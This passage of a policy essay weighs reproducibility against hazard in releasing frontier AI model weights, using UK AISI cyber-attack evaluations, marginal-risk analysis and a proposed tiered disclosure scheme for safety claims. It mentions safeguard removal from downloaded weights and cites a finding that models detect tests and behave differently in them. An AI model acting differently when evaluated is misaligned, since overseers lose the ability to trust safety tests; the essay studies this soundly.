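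The *Nature* editorial on AlphaFold 3 made a similar case for accommodating companies. The argument is serious when the withheld model is worth much more to the company than the publication. But lenient rules do not guarantee openness either. Competition was enough to make OpenAI withhold the details of GPT-4, and reportedly to make DeepMind tighten its policy, at a time when no major AI conference required weights.

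The value of a strict rule also depends on how useful the lost papers would have been. A paper that explains a new method can help other researchers even without access to the model, as AlphaFold 3's pseudocode helped those trying to rebuild it. A paper that mainly reports a closed model's high scores is a smaller loss, because readers could learn little else from it. A conference could therefore require lasting access to the model only when its scores are the main result, and accept a full description when the contribution is a method.

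## How far the argument reaches for frontier models

Premise 5 is that no stronger reason overrides the norm of letting others check results. The most serious candidate is danger to people outside science, which is greatest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. But claims about frontier models affect far more people than most scientific results do, so it matters more that others can check them.

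### Why frontier claims most need checking

A paper that overstates how accurately a small model labels newspaper articles misleads a few political scientists. If a developer wrongly reports that its best model cannot help anyone attack a power grid, it may release the model, and governments may see no reason to object. People who have never heard of the report could be harmed as a result.

Studying a weaker model instead can be misleading. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had three OpenAI models attack a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models broke in on every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A researcher who tested only GPT-5.6 Sol could have correctly reported that it could not break into such a network, but readers would have been wrong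 to assume the same of the next model.

It is less clear how well findings about open-weight models carry over to closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the best open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2, matched closed models four months older on short hacking tasks. On long attacks with many steps, it only got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The newsletter Import AI (2026) links this to the idea that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well. Its author co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or struggled to carry out a long plan.

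Premise 2 is therefore most convincing for claims about frontier models. If releasing weights had no other effects, the case for insisting on release would be strongest for these models.

### AISI's hardest test

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its simulated network, Zero Energy. AISI had planted a weak path for models to find in its earlier networks, but not in this one. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, so its true success rate under those conditions is very likely above 78 percent. It took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

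The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use, where safeguards are on.

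Someone who downloads a model's weights can often remove its safeguards, so AISI's test is a better guide to what a downloaded copy could do than to what OpenAI's customers can do. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet its "Critical" threshold. Under OpenAI's definition, a model meets that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

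The result is also hard for outsiders to check. A sceptic who used the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra might fail to break in only because the safeguards worked. Repeating the test properly requires a copy without safeguards, the version that would do the most harm if it spread. For this result, the need for such a copy makes premise 2 true but also makes premise 5 very hard to defend.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

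After publishing a model's weights, developers cannot monitor or withdraw them. AISI notes that they also cannot ban users or repair safeguards. Developers can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people with the weights can often reverse that training easily. When AISI tested recent open-weight models, their safeguards were only a minor obstacle.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by training it further for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change. Licences also offer little protection. People allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it. Researchers are working on safeguards that resist removal, but Özcan and colleagues describe these as early-stage.

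Advocates of release can answer that closed models are not safe either, and Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that users still get around the safeguards of heavily protected closed models. But unlike a developer who has released the weights, a closed developer who notices the problem can act on it.

Consent is another difficulty. Scientists might reasonably accept some risk to themselves in return for better checking of results, but the victims of a cyberattack would have had no say. As in the H5N1 case, it would be hard to justify publication to them on the grounds that it let researchers repeat an experiment.

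The objection to releasing weights applies to models with dangerous abilities, so a developer who relies on it should have evidence that its model has them. It is not an objection to open weights in general, and AISI says some of its own safety research needs them.

### The risk that one more release adds

In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by closed models, web searches and other existing tools. Under their framework, an analyst has to name a specific threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without the release, and give evidence of what the release would change. The researchers found that the evidence available at the time was insufficient to show how much risk open models added.

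The marginal risk is *H*₁ − *H*₀, where *H*₁ is the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights and *H*₀ is the expected harm if it does not. *H*₀ is more than zero because people can misuse hosted models, existing open-weight models, and models that other developers will publish later.

Suppose open-weight models will match a closed model in five months whatever its developer does. Publishing the closed model's weights today would bring unrestricted access forward by five months. The marginal risk is then the harm people would do with the model in those months, plus any later harm that defenders could have prevented with the extra time. AISI values the gap between closed and open-weight models because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything similar without safeguards.

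The marginal-risk test can also justify too much. If twelve developers in turn each published a model slightly more capable than the best one already available, each could truthfully say that its own release added little risk, but together the releases could take the public from harmless models to dangerous ones. Marginal risk is a good way to judge one release if the alternatives are fixed, but it works less well in an industry where each release helps to justify the next.

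One developer's caution may also achieve little by itself. Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, as updated in May 2025, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. But those benchmarks do not measure what Anthropic tested, so the scores do not show that R1 was equally dangerous.

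### How far behind open-weight models are

The size of the gap between open-weight and closed models depends on what one measures. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a general index of ability and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

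Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks to measure the gap between open and closed models over the years, because every benchmark reflects the time when it was made. A general index can also hide a large gap in one dangerous skill, and several tests suggest that there is such a gap in hacking.

| Test | Open-weight model | Comparison with closed models |
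|---|---|---|
| General index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days behind on 3 December 2026 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months behind at release |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months behind at release |

The gap in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But AISI cautioned that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made from April 2026.

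In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, found Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models. The Decoder reported that the leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had disabled the American models' system-level safeguards.

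The security company Irregular runs a harder set of tests, FrontierCyber, on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had success rates of 63 percent on easy challenges, 30 percent on medium ones and 39 percent on hard ones, and solved none of the "elite" challenges. Kimi K3 had no verified successes on FrontierCyber, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

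Kimi K3.1 Pro is a later model with higher general scores, but Moonshot says it deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability before publishing the weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). If the reduction worked, the 93-day figure understates how far open-weight models trail in hacking. The reduction may not last. Özcan and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether methods for removing dangerous abilities from a trained model can withstand determined retraining.

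On this evidence, publishing the weights of another model about as capable as Kimi K3 would add little risk of cyberattacks. Publishing the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra would add a great deal, because no tested open-weight model comes close to it. If the lag of four to seven months held, open-weight models would match it between about March and June 2027. That is a guess, but it shows that the hazard objection could apply to any one model for only a few months, and that the public may soon face the same hazard whatever OpenAI does.

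### The most important safety claims are the hardest to check

A developer who withholds weights on safety grounds still makes claims about the model, often that it is safe. The NeurIPS proposal from Vishwarupe and colleagues is about such claims. They define a "frontier AI safety claim" as a published statement that a highly capable model is safe enough, falls below some threshold of concern or has adequate safeguards. A test score becomes a safety claim only when those reporting it use it to argue for a decision, such as releasing the model.

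They argue that researchers in most of machine learning expect more openness when a result matters more. For frontier safety, they say, the reverse is often true, which they call an "evidential inversion". An ordinary image recognition result comes with code, weights and a fixed set of test images, while a safety score is often published as a single summary figure. When a company reports that outside experts tried and failed to get dangerous help from a model, readers may see only a prose summary, without the procedure or the reason for the threshold.

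Vishwarupe and colleagues use Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as their example because they consider its disclosure the most cooperative so far. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies published evaluations. Outsiders still could not reproduce the main safety claims, because Anthropic had redacted key sections and relied substantially on internal methods.

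Their evidence for the general pattern is weaker. They rated the reproducibility of five kinds of claim themselves, drawing on two indexes of company transparency and safety, rather than trying to reproduce a sample of claims. The inversion is plausible, but nobody has yet measured it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues list what companies typically withhold, which is mostly test prompts, scoring rules, instructions to human raters and reasons for thresholds. Someone with only the weights could run a new safety test but could not repeat the published one.

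### Public, controlled and restricted evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues would have authors list every safety claim in a paper and assign each one to a tier.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors share | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data and the exact model version | A full empirical conclusion |
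| Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is possible | The evidence, with a panel or approved auditors; a summary, with everyone | A strong conclusion, with qualifications |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only |

The table is based on the rule that claims must be limited to what reviewers can check. Suppose a company has tested whether its model helps people make biological weapons but will not show anyone the test. It may write that it ran internal tests and found nothing alarming, but it may not conclude that the model is below a danger threshold or safe to release.

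Authors would also have to state whether they tested a training version or the finished product, with or without safeguards, and in a laboratory or in real use. This would help readers see, for example, that AISI has evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened network, but not that OpenAI's customers can use it to do so.

For the controlled tier, a panel of five to seven people would examine the evidence in a secure environment and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words with the paper. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest starting with at most five papers a year, which they estimate would take 200 to 300 hours of the panel's time in total.

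### Objections to the tiers

Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections, some more convincingly than others. They have a good reply to the objection that safety evidence is too dangerous to publish, since only the public tier requires publication. The drawback is that readers of a panel's statement get a verdict without the evidence, as they do with METR's reviews of Anthropic, but this is still much better than relying on the company's word.

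They have more trouble with the objection that companies do not need NeurIPS. They reply that companies submit their most significant technical work there because peer review gives it legitimacy, and that regulators treat peer-reviewed findings differently. But the documents in their main example, Claude Mythos Preview, were reports from the company and outside evaluators. A rule for conference papers would not have applied to those reports or to AISI's report on the Astra models.

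Strict rules might also drive companies away from peer review. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that if a company cannot show its evidence even to a confidential panel, "that is information about the claim". They are right that readers should then rely on the claim less. But a company might refuse because it wants to protect a trade secret, so the refusal is only weak evidence that the claim is false.

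Another objection is that a model may behave differently in tests and in real use. The reply is that authors must state the limits of their tests, but this discloses the problem without solving it. Vishwarupe and colleagues themselves cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A reproducible test can therefore give the same misleading result every time. Closer study of the model's internals might reveal the difference between its behaviour in tests and in real use.

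Finally, the panel could leak secrets or fall under the influence of the companies it reviews. The proposed safeguards include fixed terms, logs of who has seen what, and a ban on members reviewing anyone they have written a paper with in the past five years. These are sensible, but Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that the pool of qualified reviewers is small and overlaps with the companies. Every additional conflict rule shrinks that pool. Vishwarupe and colleagues are also inconsistent about who may serve. The main text limits the panel to unaffiliated academics and staff of national AI institutes, while an appendix also admits researchers from evaluation organisations such as METR.

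On balance, the proposal is a good standard for papers, but it supports releasing weights less than advocates might hope. Its public tier requires authors to identify the model version they tested but does not require the weights. A paper can therefore draw a full conclusion from a closed model, even if the provider later retires that model.

### Options between secrecy and full release

If we should count only the risk that a release adds, we should count its benefit the same way. For a frontier model, that means asking how much better outsiders could check results with public weights than with the best safer arrangement.

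Özcan and colleagues propose that openness should depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain open. If a model exceeds a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download the weights, and others could experiment with the model in an environment that prevents access to them. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

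Letting vetted researchers download the weights meets almost every reproducibility need, but a single leak has the same effect as a public release. If each holder independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10 percent with ten holders and 63 percent with 100. Özcan and colleagues named UK Biobank as a model for this kind of access before its data turned up for sale in 2026. For the most dangerous models, it is safer to let researchers run experiments where the weights are stored.

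A short delay before releasing weights gives outsiders time to test a model before a step that cannot be reversed. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so the British and American institutes could test it first. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro again followed eleven days after the hosted launch. Maier (2026) observed in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that until then nobody outside the company could check its published numbers. A delay of eleven days is a small loss to science, but it also leaves very little time to test for danger. When the evidence about a model is unclear, Kembery and Reed suggest a sustained trial in a secure and closely monitored API.

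Releasing a model's weights when it is retired looks more promising. While a model is on sale, researchers can repeat most studies through hosted access, and they lose that access around the time the weights have become less dangerous. The OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots whose retirement dates appear earlier were 12 to 36 months old at shutdown, whereas AISI estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking. For example, when Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, anyone could already download GLM-5.2, which had matched the newer Opus 4.5 on AISI's tests of long attacks. Publishing Opus 4.1's weights then would probably have added little to the risk of cyberattacks.

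AISI's figures cover only hacking, however, and a retired model might still be ahead of open-weight ones in biology. GPT-6.2 Astra might also be retired before any open-weight model catches up with it. A developer should therefore base the release on how the model's abilities compare with what is already public, and on how well defenders have prepared, rather than on a fixed date.

A developer can also publish a smaller model built in the same way as its best one. Other researchers can then test the training method and study how such models work. But they cannot check the larger model's scores, and a dangerous ability may appear only in the larger model. The smaller model is therefore a reasonable substitute when a paper contributes a method, but not when it makes a claim about what the frontier model can or cannot do.

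Preserving the weights without releasing them, as Anthropic has promised to do, keeps every other option open.

| Option | Reproducibility need it meets | What it leaves unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Download for vetted researchers | Rerunning tests and studying internals, for years | Checks by anyone who fails the vetting |
| Release after a short delay | Nearly all, once the weights are out | Checks of the launch claims in the first days or weeks |
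| Release on retirement | Rerunning old studies after the hosted model has gone | Study of internals while the model is current |
| Release of a smaller sibling | Testing the method | Checking the larger model's scores |
| Preservation without release | None at first | Every check until the holder grants access |

For a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, hosted access now, supervised experiments on the full model, and release of the weights once they add little risk would together meet most of the norm's requirements. This arrangement mainly lacks a guarantee that the developer will follow through. Premise 5 is false for such a model today, but the danger justifies withholding the weights only while it lasts. The hazard objection is weak for the many models that add no serious capability to what people can already download.

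### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Companies also have private models that outsiders cannot query, download or rerun without the developer's permission. Developers sometimes grant it, as when AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Raschka's figures compare only publicly available models, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

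If a company publishes a result that depends on an internal model, the usual sharing norm applies, though outsiders cannot enforce it. If it publishes nothing, the norm gives outsiders no grounds to ask for access, however capable or dangerous the model is. They would have to argue from public safety instead.
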